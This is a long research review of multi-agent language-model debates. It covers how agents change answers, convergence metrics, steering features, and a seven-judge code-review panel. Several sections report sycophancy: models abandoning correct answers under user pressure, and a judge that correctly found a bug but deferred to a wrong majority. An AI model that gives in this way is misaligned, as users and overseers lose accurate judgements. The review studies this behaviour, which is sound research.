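Hostile instructions mostly weakened agreement and seldom reversed it. In same-model pairs, members reported mild agreement in 71.3% of hostile replies and mild disagreement in only 12.0%. Members of mixed pairs reported mild disagreement far more often, in 43.7% of hostile replies. Members reported strong disagreement in only 9 of 7,797 replies.

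The tone instructions concern agreement, so the labels partly measure how well the members followed them. But the members changed their text as well as their labels. Gemini's rating of the text matched the label in 81.8–92.2% of sampled replies, and almost always when the label was strong agreement. The mild labels were less reliable. Gemini rated about a fifth to a quarter of the replies labelled mild agreement as strong agreement, and 7.0–21.4% of those labelled mild disagreement as strong disagreement. A second model agreed with Gemini on 44 of 50 replies, and an author who checked the same replies agreed on 43.

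Members ended with the option they had started with in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons. The highest rate of change was 12.4%, for Terra in the same-family pairs. Three-member debates were longer and exposed each member to two others, but they produced no more change than two-member debates.

This stability is less remarkable than it looks. Without a tone instruction, members agreed so readily that many probably chose the same option as the other member at the start and had no reason to switch. A member that switched and later switched back also counts as unchanged. Qian lacked a no-peer control for the options, so some of the few changes might have happened without any debate.

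### "Strongly agree" after a disagreement

Members in pairs switched options from one turn to the next in 4.1% of cases when both were the same model, 5.2% when both were from the same family, and 4.8% when they were from different families. About half of these switches came from 55 of the 2,001 sampled turns, in which a member replied with strong agreement after the other had mildly disagreed.

The table gives the share of turns in which a member switched its option, with the number of sampled turns in parentheses. A few of the sampled turns had no option to compare.

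| Other member's message | Member's reply | Same model | Same family | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agreement | Strong agreement | 0.6% (323) | 0.0% (275) | 0.4% (244) |
| Mild disagreement | Strong agreement | 100% (16) | 100% (19) | 55% (20) |
| Mild disagreement | Mild agreement | too few (1) | 53.8% (14) | 17.5% (40) |
| Mild disagreement | Mild disagreement | 1.9% (60) | 3.1% (103) | 1.8% (116) |

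The 100% figures come from only 16 and 19 turns, and the 55% is 11 turns out of 20. Many turns also share the same question or opening exchange, so they are not independent. But members who strongly agreed with a mild objection switched in about 46 of 55 turns, while those who answered it with mild disagreement switched in about 6 of 279, a gap too large for small numbers to explain. Small numbers might explain part of the difference between 100% and 55%, since a few unusual questions could produce it.

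The words "strongly agree" are the same in the table's first two rows. A member that strongly agrees after the other member has supported it is confirming its own position, but after an objection, the member is accepting the objection and usually has to give up its position. Conversation analysts would expect the meaning to depend on the previous turn. A simple count of strong agreements would combine the 55 replies to an objection with 842 replies to strong agreement, which included about three switches.

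The design partly produces this pattern. In a pair, each message answers the other member's last one, so strongly endorsing an objection comes close to announcing a change of mind. The prompt also told members to keep their option consistent with their reply, and they wrote the reply and the label before the option. The 100% therefore shows that members who conceded followed through, unlike some of the negotiators, but not that getting a model to write "I strongly agree" would make it switch. Qian also warns that the members chose these labels themselves, so the table shows which exchanges accompany a switch, not what causes it.

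In the mixed pairs, nine members strongly agreed with a mild objection but kept their option. This may be because a member can accept a criticism of its reasons without giving up its answer, as Inkling did on the question of university as a right.

Qian prints one of the 11 mixed-pair switches, picked at random. The survey asked whether homosexuality is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. Terra had chosen "not a moral issue", arguing that an orientation harms nobody and that same-sex relationships should meet the same standards as any others. Inkling replied that the question has historically been aimed at gay people and their relationships, so "morally acceptable" was the more direct answer. Terra called this persuasive and switched. Terra rejected any condemnation of homosexuality before and after the switch, so its reading of the question changed far more than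 its moral view, and the change of option makes the shift look bigger than it was.

### Softer support for the same answer

A member can also become less sure of its answer without switching. To test for this, Qian had Qwen and Inkling pick an option with a single letter just before each turn, with reasoning switched off, and read the probability of each letter. From one turn to the next, the average probability of the option the model already held rose from 92.1% to 95.5% for Qwen and from 96.3% to 96.9% for Inkling. After an objection, it still rose by 3.0 percentage points for Qwen and fell by only 1.3 for Inkling.

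Most of this certainty was present before the members wrote their first replies. When the prompt contained only the question, Qwen gave 45.9% probability to the option it chose in its initial answer. Just before its first reply, with that answer in the prompt, the probability was 93.0%. Inkling's rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. Qian attributes the increase to the member having stated an answer. But by then the prompt also contained the other member's answer, which may often have been the same, so the two influences are hard to separate.

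The models' support for their earlier reasons was less fixed. Qian showed each model the paragraph it had written before the turn and asked it to rate its agreement with that paragraph from 1 to 7. The model had just read the other member's actual reply in one version, and filler of about the same length in the other. The filler repeated a sentence about a moderator noting the time. Only the incoming message differs between the versions, so the filler version works much like a no-peer control.

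After an objection, Qwen's most likely rating was "mostly agree" in 46 of the 55 comparisons where it had been "completely agree" after the filler. After strong agreement, the same drop occurred in 1 of 87. Inkling's most likely rating stayed at "completely agree" in 44 of 52 comparisons after an objection. Qwen's average rating fell by about one point whether it went on to concede or to object, although it conceded with strong agreement only six times. Qwen can therefore object just after its support for its own reasons has weakened. These results are based on the probabilities of a model's next answer. Other researchers have looked for similar shifts in a model's activations.

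### Forced disagreement

Members seldom objected strongly on their own, so at 300 points in the mixed pairs' debates, Qian privately instructed one member to argue against the main conclusion of the message it was answering. The other member replied without knowing about the instruction, and the debate ended there. Qian compared these replies with what had happened at the same points in the original debates.

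The forced objections changed the tone of the answers. After a forced objection, the second member replied with strong agreement in 6.3% of cases, down from 50.0% in the original debates, and with mild disagreement in 76.0%, up from 25.7%. But it changed its option only slightly more often, in 7.7% of cases compared with 6.4% originally, a difference of about four cases. Qwen's rating of its earlier reasons fell from 6.76 to 5.54, more than twice the fall in the original debates, while Inkling's again barely changed.

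The members may have been right to hold out. A member told to oppose whatever conclusion comes next will often have to defend a view that neither member finds plausible, such as that university matters more for boys. When a question has no correct answer, nobody can tell whether holding out shows good judgement or stubbornness. The instruction also lasted a single turn, whereas other experiments appoint a critic for the whole debate.

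Qian suggests that the members rarely changed their minds because they had the same prompt and much the same knowledge, so an objection seldom contained anything new. Designers should therefore give agents different information or tools instead of different temperaments. Qian did not test this, and the poor results of ordinary discussion on HiddenBench showed that different information is not enough by itself.

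### Convergence of 0.88

*The Social Laboratory* (Reza, 2025), an earlier study, seems to show the opposite, that models converge almost completely. Reza had two copies of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, debate 362 topics from Change My View, an online forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. One copy played an evidence-driven analyst and the other a values-focused ethicist, with a neutral moderator. Their final statements had an average convergence score of 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven. Reza concludes that language models have a strong natural tendency towards consensus.

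The score comes from an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector. Texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how close the directions of two vectors *u* and *v* are:

sim(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. But two texts can score high because they share a subject, even if they disagree. For example, "Uniforms reduce bullying, so schools should require them" has the same topic and most of the same words as "Uniforms do not reduce bullying, so schools should not require them". "Let children wear what they like" takes the same side as the second sentence but shares almost no words with it.

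Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024), in *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, found that standard embedding models group texts well by topic but struggle to separate opposing views on the same topic. Newer models have the same weakness. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, gave three of them a claim and an instruction to find arguments for or against it. On one set of arguments, 39.7% of what the best model retrieved was on the right topic but took the wrong side. Further training on opposed arguments cut this to 2%, but the model then made more mistakes about the topic.

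Reza's examples show that scores can be high even without consensus. In a debate about whether film critics judge films by ideology, the scores after each round were 0.793, 0.726 and 0.770. Reza presents this as a case of polarisation and a breakdown in consensus-building, yet the final score is only about 0.11 below the 0.88 average that counts as consensus. To interpret that average, we would need to know the score for two flatly opposed statements on the same topic.

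The measure does respond to something besides topic. When Reza gave two copies of another model, gpt-oss-20B, a contrarian persona, many debates under a neutral moderator ended with scores between 0.3 and 0.7. With a moderator told to build consensus, fewer debates ended below 0.7, and the most common scores were between 0.8 and 0.95. The contrarians may have taken different positions or just discussed different parts of the topic. The score doesn't distinguish these cases, and checking would require each agent's answer to a fixed question.

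The debate with the largest change of position has a similar problem. Its topic was a racist claim about who had ruined Detroit. The agents moved away from the claim almost entirely in the first round and finished with a score of 0.993. Reza credits the debate with removing the bias. But both agents were copies of one model, which might well have rejected the claim if asked alone. Two agents that reject a claim separately will agree without either persuading the other.

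### Similar words, separate stances

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) measured style, similarity and stance in the same conversations. Pairs of models, most of them small or from 2024 and 2025, debated 20 topics for 20 turns, with one model supporting a proposal and the other opposing it. Ko and Geiping also paired each model with a copy of itself. These conversations tended to settle into a style typical of the model, which they call an attractor.

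A model acting as judge rated, on a scale from −1 to 1, how far each message agreed with the one before. The average rating rose from 0.279 in the first turns to 0.688 in the last, while the share of rebuttals fell from 0.157 to 0.061. The agents also repeated more of each other's wording. For the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, the overlap between consecutive messages levelled off at about 0.67 to 0.85, where 1 means identical wording. For Grok and Claude, it reached only about 0.2.

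The other measurements do not show the steady progress towards consensus that these figures suggest. Embedding similarity stayed flat or fell as the wording became more repetitive. Ko and Geiping also had each agent fill in a questionnaire about the topic after every turn, and the answers followed no common pattern. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to drift towards neutral from either side. GPT models told to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it, while Grok kept an extreme stance throughout. Ko and Geiping told each agent in its prompt that it "intrinsically" believed its side, so an agent that kept its position may only have been following instructions.

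To compare models, Ko and Geiping subtracted the average vector for each topic, which removes much of the shared subject matter that inflates a score like Reza's. On this measure, two different models were on average 23.6% closer together at the end of a debate than at the end of separate conversations with themselves. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano were 68.0% closer, while Grok and Gemini Flash were slightly farther apart. The measure still reflects style as well as opinion. Ko and Geiping note that Grok's messages became similar to its partners' while its stance stayed separate.

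In one transcript, Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini began by debating school uniforms and ended up thanking and praising each other in nearly identical sentences. Such sentences raise the scores for agreement and shared wording but have no bearing on whether schools should require uniforms. In a debate about banning mobile phones, Claude Haiku asked whether the two agents had tested their consensus or were only reinforcing it. Gemini responded with more agreement, praising the question as "a critical metacognitive insight".

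Comparing the agents' stances directly avoids the problem of shared wording, and it shows that models sometimes converge too much. Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, recorded the opinions of 2,788 people before and after discussions in groups of four. They then had models play the same people, starting from each person's background and initial opinion. The standard deviation of privately reported opinions within a group, on a six-point scale, fell by 0.10 for the people and by 0.34 for agents using Llama-3.1-8B. In one case, a participant distrusted the mainstream news throughout, while the agent playing that participant announced "a change of heart" and finished at the opposite end of the scale.

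Qian's members may have kept their answers because they were newer and stronger models, or because they were defending opinions they had produced themselves. An agent playing someone else has less reason to produce that person's opinion again. But agents do not always abandon assigned opinions. In *Belief Engine* (2026), two agents started at +0.75 and −0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1, a gap of 1.5. A prompt asked them to reconsider after every message. After 15 rounds, a judge still placed them 1.12 apart on average.

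## Whether words of agreement or surprise steer what a model says next

In Qian's committees, members who strongly agreed with an objection usually switched to a different option. Writing "I agree" may have made them more likely to switch, or they may have been about to switch before they wrote anything.

A language model writes one model token at a time and predicts each from everything before it, including its own words. If *c* is the prompt and *w*₁, *w*₂, … *w*ₙ are the model tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

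P(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ | *c*) = P(*w*₁ | *c*) × P(*w*₂ | *c*, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *c*, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁)

Once a model opens with "you're right", it predicts the rest of its message from text that includes that phrase. People who write "you're right" often go on to concede, and models learn from what people write, so the phrase could make a changed answer more likely. Alternatively, the model may lean towards the other agent's answer as soon as it has read the message, and that leaning may produce both the phrase and the changed answer. In that case, deleting the phrase would not affect the answer. Only an experiment can distinguish these explanations, because the transcript would look the same under both.

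### Agreement before the first word

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, tested how early a model's change of answer can be detected. Three copies of a model debated multiple-choice questions or, in a no-peer control, revised their answers alone. For each reply in which an agent changed its answer, Batra and colleagues went back to the point where the agent had read the round's messages but written nothing, and made it answer immediately. The table shows how often this immediate answer matched the new answer in the agent's original reply.

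| Model | After reading other agents | No-peer control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In about half to two-thirds of the changes made in debate, the agent already favoured its new answer before it wrote anything, including any "you're right". The method doesn't simply make agents copy each other, because agents that kept their answer also gave it immediately in 97–99% of cases.

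For the remaining changes, what the agent wrote may have been decisive. Text can also undo a model's leaning. When Batra and colleagues inserted repetitions of "Let me work through this carefully" before Qwen's immediate answer, little changed. When they inserted reasoning Qwen had written for a different question, the gap between debate and the control shrank from 43.0 percentage points to 4.6. The irrelevant reasoning may just have confused the model, and it was much longer than "you're right".

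Models also give extra weight to text labelled as their own. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on two responses from the previous round, so that another agent's text appeared as the agent's own. After the swap, the odds that the agent gave that text's answer rather than the other one were about two to four times as high, depending on the model. A "you're right" that the model has just written might have a similar effect, but Batra and colleagues did not test that.

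A model can also give in without writing any words of agreement. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with views expressed to it at the expense of accuracy. They used factual questions that a model answered correctly until a user named a wrong option. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the user's opinion began to affect the last position of the prompt at around layer 12, but the answer only took shape from layer 17. When the researchers switched off a few early attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text, most of the sycophancy disappeared and accuracy on questions without an opinion barely changed. In two other models, the opinion was spread over more heads.

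When the user only asked "Are you sure?", different heads were responsible, and they suppressed the model's original answer. Adopting a stated opinion and backing down when questioned may therefore work differently inside a model, even if both begin with "you're right". But Chen and colleagues mostly had the model complete the words "I believe the answer is (", which left no room for an agreement phrase, so their results can't show what effect one would have had.

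### Sentences that tip a model towards a wrong answer

In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) tested the effect of models' own sentences. Duszenko gave science exam questions to four small reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Each conversation began with the user sharing a worry or a personal story and ended with the user suggesting a wrong answer. Without this pressure, the models answered the same questions correctly more than half the time.

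To measure the effect of one sentence, Duszenko compared two sets of continuations:

1. Cut the reasoning just before the sentence and let the model finish 20 times.
2. Cut it just after the sentence and let the model finish another 20 times.
3. Subtract the share of correct answers in the second set from the share in the first.

A sentence counts as a sycophantic anchor if including it lowers the share of correct continuations by at least 0.50. For example, if 16 of 20 continuations are correct without the sentence and 5 of 20 with it, the share falls by 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55.

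Everything before the sentence is the same in both sets, including any leaning the model had by then. If that leaning had already settled the answer, the sentence would not affect it. The difference between the sets is therefore good evidence that what a model writes can change its answer.

In a case study of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Duszenko analysed 101 responses that gave in to the user and 408 that did not, and found 1,462 sycophantic anchors. Claude Opus 4.5 sorted these into six categories. The largest, at 41%, was false rationalisation, meaning plausible but incorrect reasoning. Deferred agreement, in which the model sides with the user's answer, made up 22%, as in "The user thought it's A, and I agree because that's instinctive." Another 18% expressed confusion and then settled on the wrong answer.

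Open agreement was therefore less common than bad arguments. The shares are approximate because Claude had to put every sentence into one of the six categories, with no "none" option. For example, it classed as false rationalisation a true sentence saying that bacteria live everywhere from the deep ocean to hot springs.

An anchor also usually contains more than agreement. In one conversation, a user whose grandmother's village was destroyed by a tsunami suggests that tidal waves and sedimentation are the most common events at the edges of tectonic plates. The correct answer is earthquakes and volcanoes, which the model favours at first. Then it mentions the village and writes that it is "leaning towards tidal waves and sedimentation". The logarithm of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's drops from +5.4 to −2.4, which means the model now favours the wrong answer.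 That sentence combines sympathy, an argument and the wrong answer, so the drop can't be attributed to the sympathy or the agreement alone.

In this example, the sentence after the anchor brings the ratio back to about even, so the model is not as committed as the name "anchor" suggests. Strong anchors appeared in 87% of the responses that gave in and 13% of the others. That is about 140 responses, with an average of roughly ten sycophantic anchors in each. The share of correct continuations cannot fall by 50 percentage points more than twice unless it recovers in between, so the model must often have swung back toward the correct answer.

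Duszenko also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect sycophancy from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probes were right 55–68% of the time at the end of the prompt, where chance is 50%, and 73–78% of the time at the anchor. Duszenko concludes that sycophancy builds up during reasoning. Chen and colleagues found it earlier, but their models had to answer at once. Simple probes like Duszenko's can also miss a signal that is present. The debates fit a mixture of early and late effects, since some changes were detected before the agent wrote anything and others were not.

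### Turning up "Oh!"

Words of surprise might have the opposite effect and keep a model searching. Kim, Lai and colleagues argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) that reasoning models do well partly because their reasoning resembles a conversation, with questions, objections and changes of approach. They tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. One feature responds to words like "Oh!" in conversation, and another model summarised it as a marker of "surprise, realization, or acknowledgment".

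Kim and colleagues strengthened this feature in DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a technique known as steering. At every model token, they added the feature's direction *d*, multiplied by a strength *s*, to the activations *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + *s* × *d*

The model was solving 1,024 Countdown puzzles, in which it has to reach a target number by arithmetic. For example, it can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% without steering to 54.8% at a steering strength of 10. At −10, which suppresses the feature, accuracy fell only to 23.8%, so the unsteered model's accuracy apparently depended little on the feature.

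As controls, Kim and colleagues steered 300 random conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones, each on 16 puzzles. The "Oh!" feature raised accuracy far more than either group. The conversational features raised it only about 4 percentage points more than the non-conversational ones, so a conversational style in general explains little of the "Oh!" feature's gain. Kim and colleagues picked that feature by hand from a list of candidates, and it is unclear how many of the others would have worked as well.

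Kim and colleagues propose that the feature helps partly by making the model check its work. With steering, the model checked its result against the target about six more times per puzzle and backtracked about once more. It also set more subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often. In their statistical model, steering had a direct effect on accuracy of 0.228 and an indirect effect of 0.066 through checking, subgoals and working backwards, but not backtracking. The indirect effect was just over a fifth of the total, so most of the gain remains unexplained. Kim and colleagues also didn't control the amount of checking directly, and a model that tries more solutions will naturally check more of them.

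In human conversation, "oh" marks what someone else has just said as news. A model working alone on a puzzle has no one to tell it anything, but it can find that its sum misses the target. The steered model often continued with "Wait" and another idea, so in both cases the next step takes account of something new. The comparison goes no further, because the feature combines surprise with acknowledgement, which conversation analysts keep apart, and the steering acted at every step, whether or not the model wrote "Oh!". Inserting the word once might do nothing. In a debate, "oh" could also introduce a concession ("Oh, you're right") as easily as a new idea.

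In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues trained small models on either dialogues or monologues that solved the same puzzles, then rewarded both groups for correct answers. The dialogue-trained models learned faster. One reached 40% accuracy when its monologue-trained counterpart was at about 18%. But the dialogues contained both "Good idea" and "Wait, let me recalculate", so the result does not show which kind of remark helped.

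### Turning down agreement

If steering can strengthen surprise, it might also weaken agreement and stop agents from giving in too easily. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) tried to weaken agreement in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Buchan took the model's average activations just before it disagreed with a user, subtracted its average activations just before it agreed, and added the difference to its activations while it wrote its answers.

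In separate conversations, the user took opposite sides of each topic, saying in one that cats are better than dogs and in another that dogs are better than cats. A model that agrees with both is probably going along with the user. Steering cut agreement by 89% on the seven topics where the model agreed with both sides, and by 14% on true statements, such as that the Earth is round. Before steering, the model had agreed with both kinds of statement about equally often. Adding a random direction instead produced only a small difference between the two kinds.

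The steering therefore weakened empty agreement most, but it also weakened justified agreement. In a debate, it might stop one agent from giving in too easily and another from accepting a correct argument. Changing the prompt worked better. The original prompt asked the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation. When Buchan used neutral wording and no steering, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5%, and the model still accepted all the true statements. When he added steering to the neutral prompt, the model accepted only 70% of them.

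Buchan also reports that the two kinds of agreement occupy different regions of the model's activations, but the steering direction overlaps almost equally with both. The regions may differ partly because of subject matter, since nearly all the sycophantic topics were matters of taste and the other topics were matters of fact. Steering was much weaker on a second model, Mistral-7B, where it reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%.

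### Adding or deleting "you're right"

No published experiment appears to have added or deleted an agreement phrase in a debate while keeping the argument the same. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. One agent passed a draft to another, which had its own evidence and gave the final answer. Gong and colleagues changed only the draft's answer line and one sentence stating its conclusion, and left the rest of the reasoning alone. This significantly changed the second agent's answers in four of nine combinations of model and task. A small edit can therefore change a model's answer, but these edits changed a stated conclusion, which carries much more information than "you're right".

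*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) found that agreement across 106 models averaged 27.3 percentage points higher when a user's statement ended in "maybe?" than when it ended in "right?". This may be because "maybe?" weakens the claim, so the model has less to accept. Both studies edited words that came from someone other than the model, so neither shows how a model's own words affect what it writes next.

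To find out, researchers could take recorded debates, keep everything that agent B has read the same, and control only how its reply begins:

1. *Measure the leaning.* Make B answer before it writes anything, as Batra and colleagues did, and record the probability of each answer.
2. *Insert an opening.* Start B's reply with "You're right", "I see your argument", "I'm not convinced" or neutral words of similar length. Let B write the rest many times for each.
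3. *Delete an opening.* Take replies that B itself began with "You're right", remove the phrase, prevent B from writing it again, and let B continue.
4. *Count the flips.* Compare how often B changes its answer after each opening.

The effect of the phrase is

*E* = P(flip | "You're right") − P(flip | neutral opening)

If the phrase only reflects how B was already leaning, *E* should be about zero. If it causes agreement, *E* should be positive, and probably largest when B is undecided. For example, if B flips in 50 of 100 runs after a neutral opening and in 70 of 100 after "You're right", the phrase accounts for 20 of those 70 flips. Some of the arguments B reads should be wrong, to show whether the phrase makes B accept bad arguments as readily as good ones.

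The phrase might also affect the other agents. To test this, researchers could keep B's argument and answer word for word and add or remove only "You're right" at the top. If the other agents raise fewer objections when the phrase is included, it helps end the discussion even when B's own answer stays the same.

Researchers should check that the edits change only what they are meant to. In *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (2026), three annotators checked 540 edited messages, and some of the edits were paraphrases used as a control. For agreement tokens, a control edit could replace "You're right" with "That's correct".

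B might also never have written the inserted phrase itself, and may contradict it in the next sentence. Researchers should therefore report results separately for cases where B was reasonably likely to write the phrase. With reasoning models, a phrase inserted at the start of the visible reply may come too late to affect what follows, so researchers should also try inserting it at the start of the reasoning.

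The experiment would need many replies because flips can be rare. If B normally flips in 5% of replies, about the rate in Qian's committees, the experiment would need roughly 1,000 replies for each opening to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 8%. It would need more if many of the replies were about the same questions.

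## A seven-judge panel that became nearly unanimous in one round

Members of Qian's committees seldom changed their answers, perhaps because most of them agreed from the start. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) assembled a panel with more to disagree about. Seven models from seven providers, including GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku and Qwen3-max, judged whether each of 600 short programs was correct. Other models had written the programs as answers to standard coding exercises. Shu checked the verdicts by running each program on the exercise's full set of tests.

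The judges first decided without seeing one another's verdicts. In each of the next three rounds, every judge saw the other six judges' latest verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each, and decided again. Shu hid the judges' names and shuffled their order, so no judge could defer to a particular model. The table covers the 291 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round.

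| Round | Unanimous votes | 4–3 votes | Verdicts changed since the previous round | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 39.5% | 10 | – | 91.8% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 2 | 11.8% | 92.4% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 0 | 0.7% | 92.4% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0 | 0.1% | 92.4% |

The first round produced 93% of the total rise in unanimity, and only two of 2,037 verdicts changed in the last round. Two repeats of the first round gave almost the same result. On 141 maths problems, unanimity rose from 73.8% to 97.2% in one round.

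The majority's accuracy hardly changed because the majority was usually right before the debate, so most of the dissenters who changed their votes were correcting their own mistakes. The panel went from 24 wrong decisions to 22, and no right decision became wrong. But only 8 of the 24 wrong decisions before the debate were unanimous, while all 22 afterwards were. Shu argues that the debate removed a warning sign, since nobody could now spot a doubtful decision by its split vote.

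For these 291 programs, a split blind vote was a weak sign that the majority was wrong. About 60% of the blind votes were split, and the majority was wrong in 9% of those, compared with 7% of the unanimous ones. A 4–3 vote was a stronger sign. Among all 600 programs, the blind majority was right on 65.3% of the 4–3 votes and 85.5% of the others.

### A second look without the other judges

In a slightly larger set of 323 programs, Shu compared each first-round flip with the majority verdict among the other six judges. Excluding six flips where those judges were tied, 96.3% (260 of 270) went towards the majority. This doesn't necessarily show conformity, because there were only two possible verdicts and any dissenter that changed its verdict moved towards the majority. The count would also include a judge that corrected its own mistake without reading the other verdicts.

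To find out what the other judges contributed, Shu reran the first round from the same blind verdicts under three other conditions. In one, Shu asked each judge to take a second careful look without showing it anything from the others. In another, the judges saw the real verdicts without the reasoning. In the last, they saw invented verdicts unrelated to the program, with stock justifications. The table covers the 280 programs with readable verdicts in every condition.

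| What each judge saw | Unanimous votes | Share of the full debate's rise |
|---|---|---|
| Only the program (blind round) | 121 | – |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 219 | 69.0% |
| A request for a second look | 234 | 79.6% |
| Real verdicts without reasons | 251 | 91.5% |
| Real verdicts with reasons (full debate) | 263 | 100% |

The second look alone made 113 more votes unanimous. Real verdicts added 17, and the reasoning added 12, or 4.3 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.7 to 8.1. The other judges' influence, through pressure or argument, therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the rise. Social pressure cannot be the main reason this panel converged, although someone reading only the debate transcripts could easily think it was.

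The second look asked the judges to look again carefully. That request must have had some effect of its own, because Shu ran the judges at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output, and an identical prompt would usually have produced the same verdict. Some of the blind verdicts may also have been hasty, since the judges had to put their verdict on the first line, before their reasons. The 12 votes that the reasoning added may not all reflect persuasion, because the prompts with reasons were longer. These totals don't establish the cause of any individual flip, which would take a different experiment. A judge that would have flipped alone may still have flipped in the debate because of the others.

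Fifteen fewer votes were unanimous with random verdicts than with no verdicts, which suggests that the judges paid some attention to them. Shu adds that 89.5% of the flips in this condition went towards the random majority, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Each invented verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", to match the judges' own rate, so when the six verdicts a judge saw were not tied, the majority was "correct" about 99% of the time. The 89.5% mostly reflects judges switching from "incorrect" to "correct", which they might have done anyway.

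How often verdicts changed varied far more between judges than between conditions. GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts after seeing the other judges' real verdicts, while Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1%. The ranking was almost the same when the judges saw random verdicts instead, so how often a judge changes its verdict seems to depend more on the model than on the arguments it reads.

Plain conformity did occur. One judge had correctly found a bug but then gave in, writing, "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation." In that sentence, the judge appeals to the vote without discussing the code. On seven programs in the comparison, the panel went from a split vote to a unanimous wrong one.

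Other agents matter much more in some debates. Batra and colleagues followed groups of three copies of a small model for twelve rounds. Among groups that disagreed at first, 94–99% were unanimous by the end of a debate, compared with about 36% when the agents reconsidered alone. In Shu's panel, a single second look settled at least 71% of the split votes. A judge that rereads a program may find the same bug as the other judges, but many of Batra and colleagues' questions were about values or public policy and gave the agents less to find. The share of convergence that needs no peers therefore depends on the models and questions, so researchers have to measure it each time.

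Batra and colleagues also estimated how many independent opinions a group of three was worth:

*n* = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors. Three agents count as three voters if their errors are independent (ρ = 0) and as one voter if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). On questions on which the agents initially disagreed, three agents counted as 1.02–1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate and 1.70–2.10 after reconsidering alone. Even in three-round debates, unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than without peers.

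### What one outside check can change

Shu also tested whether outside evidence could correct the panel. Shu replaced one judge with a check that ran each program on a fifth of its tests and then voted "correct" or "incorrect," and repeated this for each of the seven judges.

Suppose the judges vote 4–3 that a program is correct and the check finds a failure. If it replaces one of the four, the vote becomes 3–4 and the decision changes. If it replaces one of the three dissenters, nothing changes. When the vote is 6–1, the most the check can do is make it 5–2. One replaced vote can therefore change a decision only when the panel is split 4–3. The effect on accuracy is

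Δ*A* = P(4–3) × [P(fix | 4–3) − P(break | 4–3)]

where "fix" means that the check overturns a wrong majority and "break" means that it overturns a right one. In the blind round, 98 of the 600 votes were 4–3, and the check raised accuracy on those by 5.8 percentage points. That makes about one point overall, and the margin of error includes zero.

For the 291 programs that lasted through every round, the check changed 8 of 2,037 decisions in the blind round and none afterwards. All eight changes were corrections, but they came from only two programs, each with four judges whose replacement tipped the vote. Two 4–3 votes remained after the first round of debate, and the check's result matched the majority in both.

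Shu advises verifying before the judges see each other's judgments, and even before they take a second look, because a second look alone removes most of the disagreement. Running fewer rounds would hardly help, since nearly all the damage happens in the first. The advice is easy to follow, but the measured benefit is small. The check corrected two programs, the same number as the debate itself.

The order also matters less if the check can overrule the panel instead of only adding a vote. A program that fails any of its tests is wrong, so it would always be right to reject such a program, whatever the judges decided. The check makes mistakes only when it passes a program whose bug would show up only in tests it did not run. Shu tried letting it overrule the panel in both directions after the debate, and only one of three reversals was right. In the other two, the panel must have rightly rejected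 faulty programs that passed the partial tests. Shu's advice is stronger when the outside check is only another fallible opinion, such as an extra model's verdict.

Agents can also express doubt through the probabilities they state, even when their answers are unanimous. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three different models debate exam questions and state a probability for every option. After the last round, the researchers flagged any unanimous answer that the models gave an average probability below 95%. This caught 79.4% of the wrong answers but also flagged 26.8% of the right ones. Shu's judges gave only a verdict, so their votes could not show how confident they were.

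### The programs that disappeared

More than half of the 600 programs dropped out of Shu's study. If any judge's output had no readable verdict, Shu removed the program from that round onwards. This left 323 programs after the first round, 300 after the second and 291 after the third. The losses were not random. Of the 98 programs with a 4–3 blind vote, 86 were lost in the first round. The blind majority had been right on 70.8% of all the programs lost in that round, compared with 92.0% of those that remained.

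Shu dealt with this by following the same programs throughout. Comparing all 600 blind votes with the surviving first-round votes would have exaggerated the rise in unanimity by about 13 percentage points. But the surviving programs were easier, and nobody knows whether the judges would have converged as quickly on the rest. The finding that debate eliminates narrow votes is based on about a dozen programs.

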